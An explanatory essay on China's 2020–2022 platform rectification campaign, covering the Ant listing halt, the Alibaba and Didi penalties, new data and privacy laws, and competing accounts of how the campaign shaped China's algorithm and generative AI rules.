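# China's platform rectification campaign of 2020–2022 and its legacy for AI regulation

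## What the campaign did, from the halted Ant listing to the Didi fine

China's platform rectification campaign used enforcement and new rules against the country's large consumer internet platforms, companies that connect buyers with sellers or passengers with drivers. It ran from November 2020, when regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments and lending company Ant Group, to mid-2022, when the Communist Party leadership told regulators to complete it. In between, regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba for monopoly conduct, had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from app stores and brought new data laws into force. The campaign matters to people who study artificial intelligence because one of its main enforcers wrote China's first rules on algorithms during the same months.

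Three regulators carried out most of the campaign, and each led one of its three best-known cases. The People's Bank of China (PBOC) is the central bank and a main regulator of financial technology, alongside separate commissions for banking and for securities. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has enforced competition law since a 2018 government reorganisation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a Party body and a state agency, regulates online content, data security and most AI services open to the public.

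### Ant and the central bank

Ant grew out of Alibaba's payments business. By 2020 it was also making unsecured consumer loans on a vast scale through two apps, Huabei and Jiebei. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 at a valuation of roughly $310 billion. McGregor (2020) pointed out that this would have made Ant worth more than any of China's four big state-owned banks.

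Ant lent very little of its own money. Caixin (2020), working from the prospectus, put the consumer credit outstanding on Ant's platforms at 1.73 trillion yuan in June 2020. About 98% of it was either underwritten by partner banks or packaged into securities and sold to investors. A company that picks the borrowers while others bear most of the losses has a weak incentive to lend carefully. Chinese regulators had also just seen peer-to-peer lending, another kind of online lending, collapse. In a forum run by Stanford's DigiChina project (2023), Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, put investors' losses at some 800 billion yuan.

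On 24 October 2020 Ant's co-founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech at a finance summit in Shanghai. In the translation published by the newsletter Interconnected, he said "we cannot use yesterday's way to manage the future" and likened the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, to a "seniors club". He also said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral instead of using data to assess borrowers.

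Nine days later, on 2 November, the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma to what Fortune (2020) called a rare joint meeting. Regulators also published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Caixin (2020) compared this with the 2% that Ant's licensed lending subsidiaries had contributed to a total credit balance of more than 2.1 trillion yuan, including loans to small businesses. If all of that balance had counted as joint lending, Ant would have had to increase its contribution from about 42 billion yuan to about 630 billion.

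The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* cites the summons and changes in the regulation of financial technology, which together meant that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022) recounts that many Western outlets treated the suspension as punishment for the speech. The speech may well explain the timing, but it is a poor explanation of the substance, since the PBOC had moved in September to bring companies like Ant under its supervision as financial holding companies, and officials are unlikely to have drafted detailed lending rules from scratch in nine days.

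In late December 2020 the four regulators called Ant in again. The People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks* lists their demands. Ant was to return to its origins in payments, get a licence for its credit-scoring business, and form a holding company with enough capital. Ant agreed to the holding company in April 2021, according to Caixin's *Ant Group to Remake Itself to Fall in Line With Regulators* (2021). A senior fellow at the Peterson Institute wrote in the DigiChina forum that by January 2023 Ant had been forced to sell half of its lending business to state companies, and Ma had lost control of the group.

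The penalty came only in July 2023, when regulators took 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million) from Ant and its affiliates, including confiscated illegal income (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). The violations included failings in corporate governance, consumer protection and anti-money-laundering checks (Caixin, 2023), the sort of failings for which regulators fine banks. Ma had wanted regulators to judge Ant as a technology company, but they refused.

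### Alibaba and the market regulator

The Alibaba case concerned a practice known in China as "choose one of two". Alibaba pressed merchants on its Taobao and Tmall marketplaces to stay off rival sites, and those who refused risked being ranked lower in its search results. The rival retailer JD.com had complained to regulators about this in 2015. In June 2019, according to a chronology by TechNode (2021), the appliance maker Galanz accused Tmall of dropping its goods from search results after it declined to leave another competitor, Pinduoduo. That October, Alibaba's head of public relations dismissed the matter as a "non-issue". In November the market regulator, SAMR, reminded more than 20 e-commerce companies that forced exclusivity was illegal. It opened a formal investigation of Alibaba only in December 2020, some weeks after the Ant suspension.

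SAMR announced its decision on 10 April 2021 and published its reasons, which Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* quotes at length. A finding of dominance depends first on how the market is defined. Alibaba wanted to count only platforms on which businesses sell to consumers, excluding those on which individuals sell to one another. SAMR rejected this in sixteen paragraphs, arguing that a platform provides much the same service to both kinds of seller and can switch between them by changing its own rules. In the wider market, Alibaba had 71% of the ten main platforms' service revenue in 2019, and 62% of the value of all goods sold online.

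SAMR then asked whether merchants could realistically leave. It found that Alibaba's search-ranking algorithms determined how many shoppers a merchant reached, and that 98% of Alibaba's customers stayed from one year to the next. A merchant who left would also lose years of sales records and customer reviews. Pekingnology pointed out a weakness in the case. Alibaba's share of revenue had fallen from 86% in 2015, so SAMR was finding dominance in a market that was becoming less concentrated.

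The fine is easy to reconstruct. The Anti-Monopoly Law, China's competition statute, allowed a penalty of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. SAMR chose 4% and applied it to Alibaba's 2019 sales within China:

0.04 × 455.712 billion yuan = 18.228 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion.

The same law allowed a fine of between about 4.6 billion and 45.6 billion yuan. Alibaba paid less than half the maximum, but still about three times the previous antitrust record of 6.088 billion yuan, which the law firm Han Kun dates to 2015.

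Alongside the fine, SAMR issued sixteen points of guidance, several of them about software. It told Alibaba to keep its search and ranking algorithms "objective and neutral" and not to use data or algorithms to shut out competitors. Alibaba also had to send SAMR a report on its own compliance every year for three years. SAMR thus made demands about a platform's algorithms in a competition case almost a year before the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect.

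Alibaba waived its right to a hearing and offered no defence, and Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba* notes that the decision came four days after SAMR presented its objections. Nobody tested the reasoning in public, but other companies could read it and work out what to stop doing. Later that year, SAMR fined the food-delivery company Meituan about 3% of its domestic revenue.

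### Didi and the internet regulator

Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion, although officials had reportedly told it to wait. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the company. This procedure determines whether a company's activity endangers national security, and the CAC had never before used it on a platform. The CAC barred Didi from registering new users and had app stores remove the company's apps, 26 of them according to China Briefing's *China Eases its Crackdown on the Technology Sector* (2022). Didi delisted from the New York exchange in June 2022.

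The CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) on 21 July 2022, and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022) translates the decision and the accompanying official answers to journalists. The CAC counted sixteen violations. Didi had taken almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and collected 107 million facial recognition records from passengers without good cause. It had stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text. It had also analysed nearly 54 billion records of where people meant to travel without clearly telling passengers.

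Whether the CAC fined DiDi the maximum depends on which revenue is counted. The Personal Information Protection Law, the privacy statute of 2021, caps fines at 5% of the previous year's turnover without specifying whether that means turnover in China or worldwide. DiDi (2022) reported total revenue of 173.827 billion yuan for 2021, including 160.521 billion from its "China Mobility" segment, essentially the domestic ride business. The fine was 4.6% of total revenue and 5.0% of the segment's revenue. Law firms' accounts differ accordingly. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) describes the fine as close to the cap, while DLA Piper (2022) describes it as reaching the cap.

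DLA Piper is very probably right about the method, because five per cent of 160.521 billion is 8.026 billion, which matches the fine to the nearest million. The cap would have been 8.691 billion if it were based on total revenue. The state could have punished Didi more severely. A Shanghai lawyer told the state-run Global Times (*China's ride-hailing giant Didi fined $1.2b for 16 legal breaches*, 2022) that the CAC could have sought up to ten times Didi's illegal income under the other two laws in the case, and that it could have suspended the company's domestic business or revoked its licence.

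Outsiders have to work backwards like this because the CAC never published its calculation. Its decision is two paragraphs long. In its longer answers to journalists, the CAC accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and called its conduct "despicable", but it withheld its findings on national security and did not mention the New York listing. In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), the legal scholar Jamie Horsley contrasted this with SAMR's detailed decision on Alibaba and concluded that other companies had been left "in the dark". Mingli Shi, another contributor, was struck that a case that began over cybersecurity had ended mainly as a privacy case, with no explanation of the change.

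Shi also objected that the CAC had applied the privacy law retroactively. The law took effect in November 2021, and the CAC dated Didi's violations from June 2015. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the CAC replied that the violations had continued throughout and so had breached each law from the day it came into force. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017 and the Data Security Law in September 2021. The CAC's answer is reasonable for anything Didi was still doing in 2022, but it does less to justify the size of the fine. The CAC cited 64.7 billion pieces of mishandled data as a reason for severity, but that total covers seven years, with no separate figure for the last nine months, the only period in which a 5% fine was available.

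### The turn to "normalised supervision"

The leadership had decided to end the campaign before the Didi fine. On 16 March 2022 the State Council's financial stability committee promised more transparent regulation of platforms. On 29 April the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, called on officials to complete the "special rectification" and move to "normalised supervision". ChinaFile's *Is Beijing Changing Tack on Big Tech?* (2022) linked these signals to the economic damage from Covid lockdowns.

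"Normalised" supervision could still be strict. In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, who headed the banking regulator, declared the rectification of platforms' financial businesses "basically complete". The Peterson Institute fellow in the DigiChina forum warned against reading much into this, because Guo spoke only for finance and neither the CAC nor SAMR had made a similar announcement. Didi was taking new users again that month, but Ant was not fined until six months later. The campaign stopped being a political priority in the spring of 2022, regulators closed its open cases one at a time over the following year, and the new laws remained in force.

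### What to call it, and why Beijing did it

English-language coverage mostly called the campaign a "tech crackdown". Creemers argued in the DigiChina forum that "tech" was too broad, since robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology went nearly untouched and venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. He also objected to "crackdown" because it suggests something temporary, whereas he saw a permanent change in how China governs platforms. He prefers "rectification". He is right about the scope, but "rectification" is the regulators' own term and implies that there was something to put right.

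Observers agree less about the campaign's motives. *The Great Rectification* (Creemers 2023) identifies six policy goals: managing economic risk, keeping control of content, answering new social concerns, correcting market imbalances, limiting foreign risks and supporting the development of technology. Other commentators think the Party would not tolerate private power on this scale, and some suspect a fight between factions. Creemers has asked why Tencent and Didi suffered too if Ma was the target. This is evidence against a personal vendetta, but it does little to weaken the private-power explanation, since a Party worried about private power in general would go after several companies. The CAC's language about Didi reads more like a response to disobedience than to bad data practice.

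"Common prosperity", the leadership's slogan for narrowing inequality, fits the official pressure on platforms to treat couriers and small merchants better. It fits the three big cases less well, as none of the penalties was based on pay or inequality. Rivalry with the United States is most relevant to Didi, and Zhang argues that the campaign gave Beijing leverage to steer companies away from foreign stock markets and towards advanced technology. The official aim throughout was the "healthy development" of the sector. That phrase could cover almost anything, but the central bank used it in its statement on Ant in December 2020, so officials did not invent it later to justify a retreat.

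Zhang focuses more on how China regulates than on why. On her account, regulators hold back while the leadership favours growth, problems accumulate, and every agency rushes to act when the leadership signals a change. Alibaba's case follows this pattern closely. After years of complaints, regulators gave it a mild warning in 2019, then a record fine within months of the Ant suspension. It seems likely that the agencies' existing concerns determined most of what they demanded, and that the leadership determined when they acted and how hard.

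The campaign's legacy for AI regulation is a separate dispute, with three main accounts. The first is that the campaign supplied the laws behind the AI rules and gave the CAC the power to enforce them. The second is that those rules come mainly from much older controls on online content, which would have reached AI even without the campaign. The third is that Beijing learned from the campaign's economic cost to regulate AI more lightly.

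## The case that the campaign supplied the laws and powers behind the AI rules

Before the campaign, the CAC could impose few fines that a large company would notice. Library of Congress' *China* (2026), which compares the old and new versions of the Cybersecurity Law, gives the old maximum as 100,000 yuan for an ordinary network operator that neglected its basic security duties. In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan. People who credit the campaign with the foundations of Chinese AI regulation have this kind of increase in fines in mind.

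Supporters of this view argue that AI rules are worth little unless a regulator can punish those who break them, and that the CAC's rules on algorithms and AI contain almost no penalties. The CAC relies instead on the penalties in national laws, two of the most important of which took effect in late 2021, during the campaign. The Alibaba and Didi cases showed companies that regulators would use such laws against even the biggest firms in the country.

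### How the 2018 reorganisation concentrated power

The institutional part of the argument starts before the campaign, in March 2018, when the Party leadership launched a reorganisation of more than eighty central Party and state bodies. The reorganisation created no single agency for platforms but concentrated authority within separate fields, more in some than in others. Researchers have called this "domain-specific centralisation". They measure it by how many agencies hold a veto in a field, how far the lead agency can decide without deferring to other departments, and how closely Party and state bodies overlap.

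Finance remained the least centralised area of platform regulation. The government merged the banking and insurance commissions and gave the central bank the job of drafting the main laws for both industries, but three agencies still had a veto, down from four. The securities regulator, eager to lift investors' confidence, approved Ant's listing in about two months while the central bank was preparing tighter rules for companies like Ant. On this reading, the listing collapsed so abruptly because the two regulators were pursuing different aims.

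Competition enforcement became moderately centralised. Until 2018 one agency handled price cases, another reviewed mergers, and a third, with an antitrust team of about a dozen people, dealt with other abuses of dominance. SAMR took over all this work, but its antitrust bureau still answered to the rest of the ministry. Proponents of the thesis associate this degree of centralisation with the Alibaba case, in which SAMR published its reasoning and chose a fine well below the maximum.

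Data security became the most centralised area of regulation. The CAC moved directly under the Party's Central Committee, and it shares its staff with the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. Its remit grew from online content to include data security and privacy. Proponents describe it as the only agency with a veto in this field. They believe this centralisation led to the Didi case, in which the CAC intervened suddenly and imposed a huge fine with very little explanation.

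The neat match between degrees of centralisation and the three cases is weak evidence. With one case in each field, nobody can separate the effect of centralisation from the other differences between Ant, Alibaba and Didi. The supposed effect also changes direction, since too little centralisation would make regulators abrupt, too much would make them arbitrary, and a moderate amount would make them orderly. Three cases could fit almost any pattern of that kind. The most centralised regulator, the CAC, was also not the fastest overall. It moved quickly at the start but took more than a year to finish with Didi, while SAMR finished with Alibaba in under four months.

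The law also divides authority over data among several bodies, which is hard to square with the idea that the CAC holds the only veto. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the Data Security Law, a central Party body sets national policy, ministries supervise data in their own industries, the police and state security organs have their own duties, and the CAC coordinates the security of network data. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2024* (2024) states: "There is no centralised regulatory body." The AI rules follow the same pattern. Four agencies issued the algorithm recommendation rules and seven issued the generative AI measures, with the CAC leading but needing the others' signatures.

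Proponents of the thesis accept that centralisation did not cause the campaign, but call it a precondition without which enforcement would have been slower and more fragmented. This claim is sensible, but it gives the campaign a smaller role. If the CAC gained its position in 2018, the campaign can only have shown companies how much power that position carried.

SAMR gained more from the campaign itself. In November 2021 the State Council raised SAMR's antitrust division to vice-ministerial rank, and its staff grew by a quarter the following year. Creemers argues in The Wire China that SAMR used competition policy to raise its profile and win more funding.

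### What the laws require of algorithms

The Data Security Law matters to AI, though it hardly mentions algorithms, because it defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. That includes training data and logs of users' conversations. Organisations that handle "important data", a category that regulators define in catalogues, must carry out regular risk assessments. The state may also review any data handling that could affect national security, and the decision is final.

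The campaign had the most influence on the revised cybersecurity review rules, which took effect in February 2022. They require any platform that holds personal information on more than a million users to apply for a review before it lists abroad. The CAC proposed this requirement eight days after it announced its review of Didi, almost certainly in response to the company's listing in New York. The threshold is low enough to cover most successful consumer apps, including any popular chatbot whose owner wants a foreign listing.

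The Personal Information Protection Law goes furthest in regulating how algorithms treat people. Its Article 24 covers automated decisions, which software makes after analysing someone's habits, interests, health, finances or credit. China Daily's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) gives the article in English. Companies must make automated decisions transparent and their results fair, and may not use them to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. A company that targets content or advertising at individuals must also offer a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or a convenient way to refuse. If an automated decision significantly affects a person's rights, that person may ask for an explanation and refuse to have software alone decide.

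The ban on unfair pricing answered a common complaint in China that platforms charge customers more after learning how much they will pay. An analysis by DigiChina (2021) warned that the ban would be hard to enforce. Customers had accused ride-hailing and travel platforms of the practice based on the prices they saw, without access to the code. A regulator would have to work out whether a price difference came from profiling or from an innocent cause such as a change in demand.

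The CAC put the same ideas into its own rules. It published draft algorithm recommendation rules (translated by DigiChina, 2021) on 27 August 2021, a week after the legislature passed the privacy law. The final version includes the ban on unfair pricing, the option to switch off personalisation and a duty to explain algorithms that have a major effect on users.

Competition law changed last. The amended Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since August 2022, forbids companies from using data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to engage in monopolistic conduct. SAMR had already examined search-ranking algorithms in the Alibaba case under the old law, so the amendment mostly confirmed an existing power.

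### How the AI rules borrow their penalties

Chinese regulations usually open by naming the laws they are based on. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the algorithm recommendation rules lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and an older regulation on internet information services. Digital Policy Alert's *China* lists the same four for the deep synthesis rules. The generative AI measures, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), keep the three laws and replace the older regulation with a law on scientific and technological progress. Of the three laws common to all these rules, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law date from the campaign, while the Cybersecurity Law is older.

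The penalties show that the AI rules depend in practice on the laws listed in their opening articles. A Chinese ministry can create only warnings and modest fines through its own rules, so any heavier penalty has to come from a law.

| Law or rule | In force | Ordinary maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | March 2022 | 100,000 yuan |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | No fine of their own |
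| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | January 2026 | 10 million yuan |
| Data Security Law | September 2021 | 10 million yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended | August 2022 | 10% of the previous year's sales |

The CAC fined Didi about 80,000 times the most it could impose under the algorithm recommendation rules alone. If no other laws or powers backed those rules, a large platform could treat a fine under them as a minor business expense.

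However, the borrowed penalties cover only part of what the AI rules require. A company whose shopping app uses customers' personal data to charge loyal buyers more breaches the privacy law and risks a fine based on its turnover. If the app fails to remove banned content, the Cybersecurity Law applies, with a maximum fine of 10 million yuan. But none of these laws requires a company to enter its algorithm in the CAC's registry. A company that fails to do so can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan under the algorithm recommendation rules, and only if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious.

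The generative AI measures leave a similar gap. When no law covers a breach, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Suspension might well hurt a chatbot company more than a fine, but Chinese regulators were closing websites long before 2020. The campaign's laws therefore add the most when an AI system misuses personal data and the least when a company breaks a duty that exists only for AI.

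### Laws that were already on their way

The dates weaken the claim that the campaign produced these laws. Creemers puts the start of drafting in 2018. Inside Privacy's *China Enacts Data Security Law* (2021) dates the first public draft of that law to July 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) of the first draft of the privacy law appeared on 21 October 2020, three days before Jack Ma's speech in Shanghai. That draft already capped fines at 5% of turnover, the limit the CAC later applied to Didi. DigiChina traces the privacy law to a failed attempt at legislation more than fifteen years earlier.

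China would very probably have passed both laws without the campaign, but the campaign may have changed their details. The second draft of the privacy law, from April 2021, already required fair and transparent automated decisions and let people opt out of them. According to DigiChina, the final text that August added an explicit ban on price discrimination, a right to move one's data to another service, and some extra duties for large platforms. SAMR proposed two regulations against discriminatory pricing in the same weeks. These additions all deal with platforms' behaviour and came at the height of the campaign, so a connection is likely, although the evidence is mostly the timing.

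The campaign's laws influenced the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025 with effect from January 2026. The amendment introduced fines of 500,000 to 2 million yuan for security failures with severe consequences, and 2 million to 10 million for the worst. The Data Security Law has the same two bands, so the drafters seem to have used it as a model. The CAC can now impose these heavier penalties, which it helped to write. According to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, one of the two principal drafters was the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which is the CAC under its Party name.

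The amendment also gave the law its first article on AI, Article 20. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. None of the law's penalty articles refers to Article 20, so regulators cannot fine a company for breaching it. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the change as "embedding AI governance into a fundamental national security law", which makes the article sound stronger than it is.

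Article 20 puts into statute an approach that the deep synthesis rules and the generative AI measures had already established, according to Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar in Beijing, in the Party newspaper article *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (translated by Cowhig, 2026). By 2025, then, the CAC's AI rules were influencing national law, which is hard to explain if they were only an extension of laws from the campaign.

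### The powers in use in 2026

Competition law provides the best recent evidence that the system outlived the campaign. On 25 July 2026 SAMR penalised Trip.com, China's largest online travel company, for abusing its dominance in hotel bookings. It fined the company 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains, a total of 5.179 billion yuan, or US$765 million (Chen, 2026, *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty*). SAMR also ordered the company to refund about 122 million yuan that it had taken from hotels' deposits.

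China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026) describes how Trip.com sorted hotels into classes. Hotels with a "special label" were more visible to people searching for rooms, on condition that they sold online only through Trip.com. Hotels with a "gold label" or no label had to give Trip.com the lowest price on the internet. If a hotel offered a better price elsewhere, Trip.com could lower its own listed price automatically, show the hotel to fewer customers, remove its label or take money from its deposit.

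The fine was 7.5% of Trip.com's 2025 sales in China, which implies sales of about 46.9 billion yuan. Adding the confiscated gains brings the total to about 11% of those sales. In 2021, Alibaba paid a fine of 4% of its domestic sales, and Meituan paid about 3%. Trip.com's fine, the largest of the three relative to sales, came four years after the Politburo told officials to complete the rectification.

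The campaign's large fines on Alibaba and Meituan evidently did not stop Trip.com from seeking exclusivity by less obvious means. SAMR found that Trip.com had been tying hotels to its platform since 2020, so the practice was under way while SAMR was punishing the other two companies for tying merchants to theirs. According to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026), SAMR received multiple complaints in 2025 and opened its investigation in January 2026. A Beijing lawyer told China Daily that earlier cases had mostly concerned open demands for exclusivity, whereas SAMR now had to examine how contracts, labels, traffic and algorithms worked together.

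Alibaba's search rankings had been central to the 2021 decision, so it was a stretch for Xinhua to call this China's first case against new forms of monopolistic conduct made possible by digital technology. The automatic price changes do bring the case closer to AI regulation, because software was acting for Trip.com against the hotels' own pricing decisions. SAMR did not need an AI rule to punish this. The algorithm recommendation rules also prohibit using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, but they leave the penalty to other laws. SAMR could presumably respond in the same way if a dominant company used a more capable AI system to set prices or steer customers.

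Three weeks before the Trip.com decision, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the E-Commerce Law. *Safeguards in pipeline for e-commerce* (2026) describes it as the first major revision since the law took effect in 2019. According to Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft amendment to e-commerce law* (2026), the draft's twenty provisions would extend the law beyond platforms and merchants to other participants in the platform economy, revise platforms' liability and give regulators more tools for routine oversight. Another clause would let China retaliate against foreign measures that discriminate against its e-commerce companies, much as the Data Security Law already does for trade in data and data technology.

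The draft's application to AI is less clear. *China Moves to Govern the Platform Economy It Built* (2026), an opinion article from China Economic Net, counts "automated shopping agents" among the participants the draft would cover. Xinhua's summary does not mention such agents, and it attributes the call for stronger oversight of algorithms to the five-year plan for 2026–2030, not to the draft. If the final law covers software that shops for customers, SAMR would gain a direct role in regulating consumer AI, where the CAC has so far written most of the rules.

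## The case that the AI rules grew from control of online content

Scholars who doubt that the platform campaign produced China's AI rules start from the CAC's original job, controlling online content. The agency had objected to recommendation algorithms for years before regulators halted Ant's listing.

Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced the terms and requirements in the finished rules back through state media, earlier regulations and conversations with people who had advised the drafters. In his account, worry about online content prompted both the algorithm recommendation and deep synthesis rules, and journalists, companies and other agencies then widened them.

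In the DigiChina forum of 2023, a junior fellow at the Asia Society argued that censorship and technology regulation had both intensified since 2020 but served different purposes, and that observers were wrong to lump them into a single crackdown. This supports half of the case, because it means censorship did not need a campaign to drive it. But the fellow counted rules on "runaway algorithms" as ordinary technology regulation that every country needs, and the history better supports Sheehan's finding that those rules began as content control.

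### Toutiao, face swaps and a Party mandate

Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") is a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Its software picks stories to suit each reader, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that month that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary than ever. In September 2017 the newspaper's website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, saying they spread vulgar material, trapped readers in "information cocoons" and harmed original work.

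Regulators soon acted on the criticism. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the company replaced its social news feed with one promoting the Party's account of events. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes, and Zhang apologised in public.

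Toutiao had faults, including misleading medical advertisements, but Sheehan thinks the decisive issue was who chose the news. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had handed that choice to software that followed readers' interests. The episode also shows that the CAC already knew how to discipline a platform before the campaign. It had removed a leading app from stores more than three years before it did the same to Didi.

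Deepfakes, realistic images or sounds made with AI, caught regulators' attention a little later. In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one actress's face with another's. It spread quickly, and he withdrew it within two days. In April a legislative subcommittee proposed that the civil code ban the use of information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and alarm about privacy followed.

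The CAC issued two sets of content rules at the end of that year. The first, in November, covered online audio and video. It banned using deep learning to make fake news and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with the technology. Judging from the timing and the public debate, Sheehan believes Zao probably prompted these rules. The second set, in December, sorted online content into material to encourage, discourage or ban. It directed platforms to make their personalisation algorithms favour the first group and to manually intervene in lists of trending topics.

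During 2019 the CAC also had an industry alliance set up a technical committee to work on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the automatic detection of illegal content. The Party's Central Committee then called for rules on the first two in a five-year outline on law and society, published on 7 December 2020, about five weeks after Ant's listing collapsed. Given how long the CAC had been working on both problems, the campaign is unlikely to be the reason the outline included them.

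### What the two sets of rules require

The algorithm recommendation rules cover software that generates, personalises, ranks or filters information, and software that dispatches work, but they do not use the phrase "artificial intelligence". According to DigiChina's translation of the final text, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), platforms must "vigorously disseminate positive energy" and show approved material on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. They must keep databases for recognising illegal content, and they may not use banned keywords to build a profile of a user's interests. The rules also forbid fake accounts, fake likes, manipulated rankings, and algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending.

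Users can switch off personalisation and delete the tags a platform has attached to them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing about the draft in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), doubted that deleting tags would give users much control. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, relies at least as much on what people watch and for how long as it does on tags. Platforms must also protect children from harmful recommendations and take account of older people's needs.

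Some user rights are weaker in the final algorithm rules than in the draft. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), a user seriously affected by an algorithm could demand both an explanation and a remedy. The final version keeps the right to an explanation but replaces the right to a remedy with a general reference to legal liability. It also drops a ban on discriminatory user tags and adds a ban on generating fake news.

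The CAC then published draft deep synthesis rules in January 2022 and issued the final text that November with the industry and police ministries, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules have applied since 10 January 2023 to AI that creates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Output must "adhere to the correct political direction", and providers must check users' prompts and the resulting output, by machine or by hand. They must also register users under their real names and, if a tool edits someone's face or voice, remind the user to get that person's consent.

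Everything these tools produce must carry a technical mark that identifies it as synthetic. Content that might mislead the public must also carry a visible label. The rules also cover companies that supply the underlying technology to others. These companies must assess the technology's security and file their algorithms with the CAC.

### What a registry filing contains

The algorithm recommendation rules created the registry, and the deep synthesis rules extended it. A company must file within ten working days of launching a service if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning it could sway opinion or bring people together to act. The filing includes the company's name, the type of algorithm, the form of service, where the company uses the algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to make public. If the paperwork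 is complete, the CAC has thirty working days to issue a number, which the company must display on its site or app. Under the rules, the registry records services already running, although regulators later made chatbot companies wait for acceptance before launch.

The CAC publishes much less than it collects. The first public entries, from August 2022, gave basic details and briefly described how each algorithm worked in non-technical terms. Sheehan found out more from a user manual on the registry's website, which includes screenshots of the filing process. The CAC asks whether the input data contain biometric or identity information, and asks for a list of all the datasets, open-source or made in-house, that the company used to train the algorithm. The company also uploads its security self-assessment, which stays private.

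The test for who must file comes from content control. The CAC had used the same phrase about public opinion and mobilisation in a 2018 document on security assessments for internet services, and Sheehan thinks that document is probably also the model for the self-assessment. In practice the registry covers more than content control. The first batch included apps that recommend parenting advice, and the food-delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me filed the algorithms that set their couriers' delivery times.

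### Where the clauses came from

The evidence for each clause's origin varies in strength.

| Clause or feature | Probable origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion of approved content | CAC content rules, December 2019 | Wording of the rules |
| Ban on algorithmic fake news | CAC audiovisual rules, November 2019 | Wording of the rules |
| Labels on synthetic media | CAC audiovisual rules, November 2019 | Wording of the rules |
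| Protection of delivery workers | Magazine exposé, September 2020 | Interviews with drafting advisers |
| Ban on algorithmic monopoly conduct | SAMR, late 2021 | Inference from timing |
| The term "deep synthesis" | Tencent report, May 2020 | State media archives; route into the rules unknown |
| Algorithm registry | Older Chinese filing systems, perhaps New York City | Earlier registries; foreign influence is inference |

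The evidence that the AI rules grew from control of online content is strongest for their content clauses, because anyone can compare the texts. For example, the algorithm recommendation rules refer platforms to the existing regulations on the online "content ecology" for how to handle harmful material.

The monopoly clause is the most obvious sign of the campaign's influence. The CAC issued the August 2021 draft alone. By December, SAMR was a co-signatory and the text had a new article against using algorithms for monopolistic conduct. Sheehan and the editors at DigiChina both infer that SAMR wanted the new article, which is plausible because the agency had fined Alibaba and Meituan that year.

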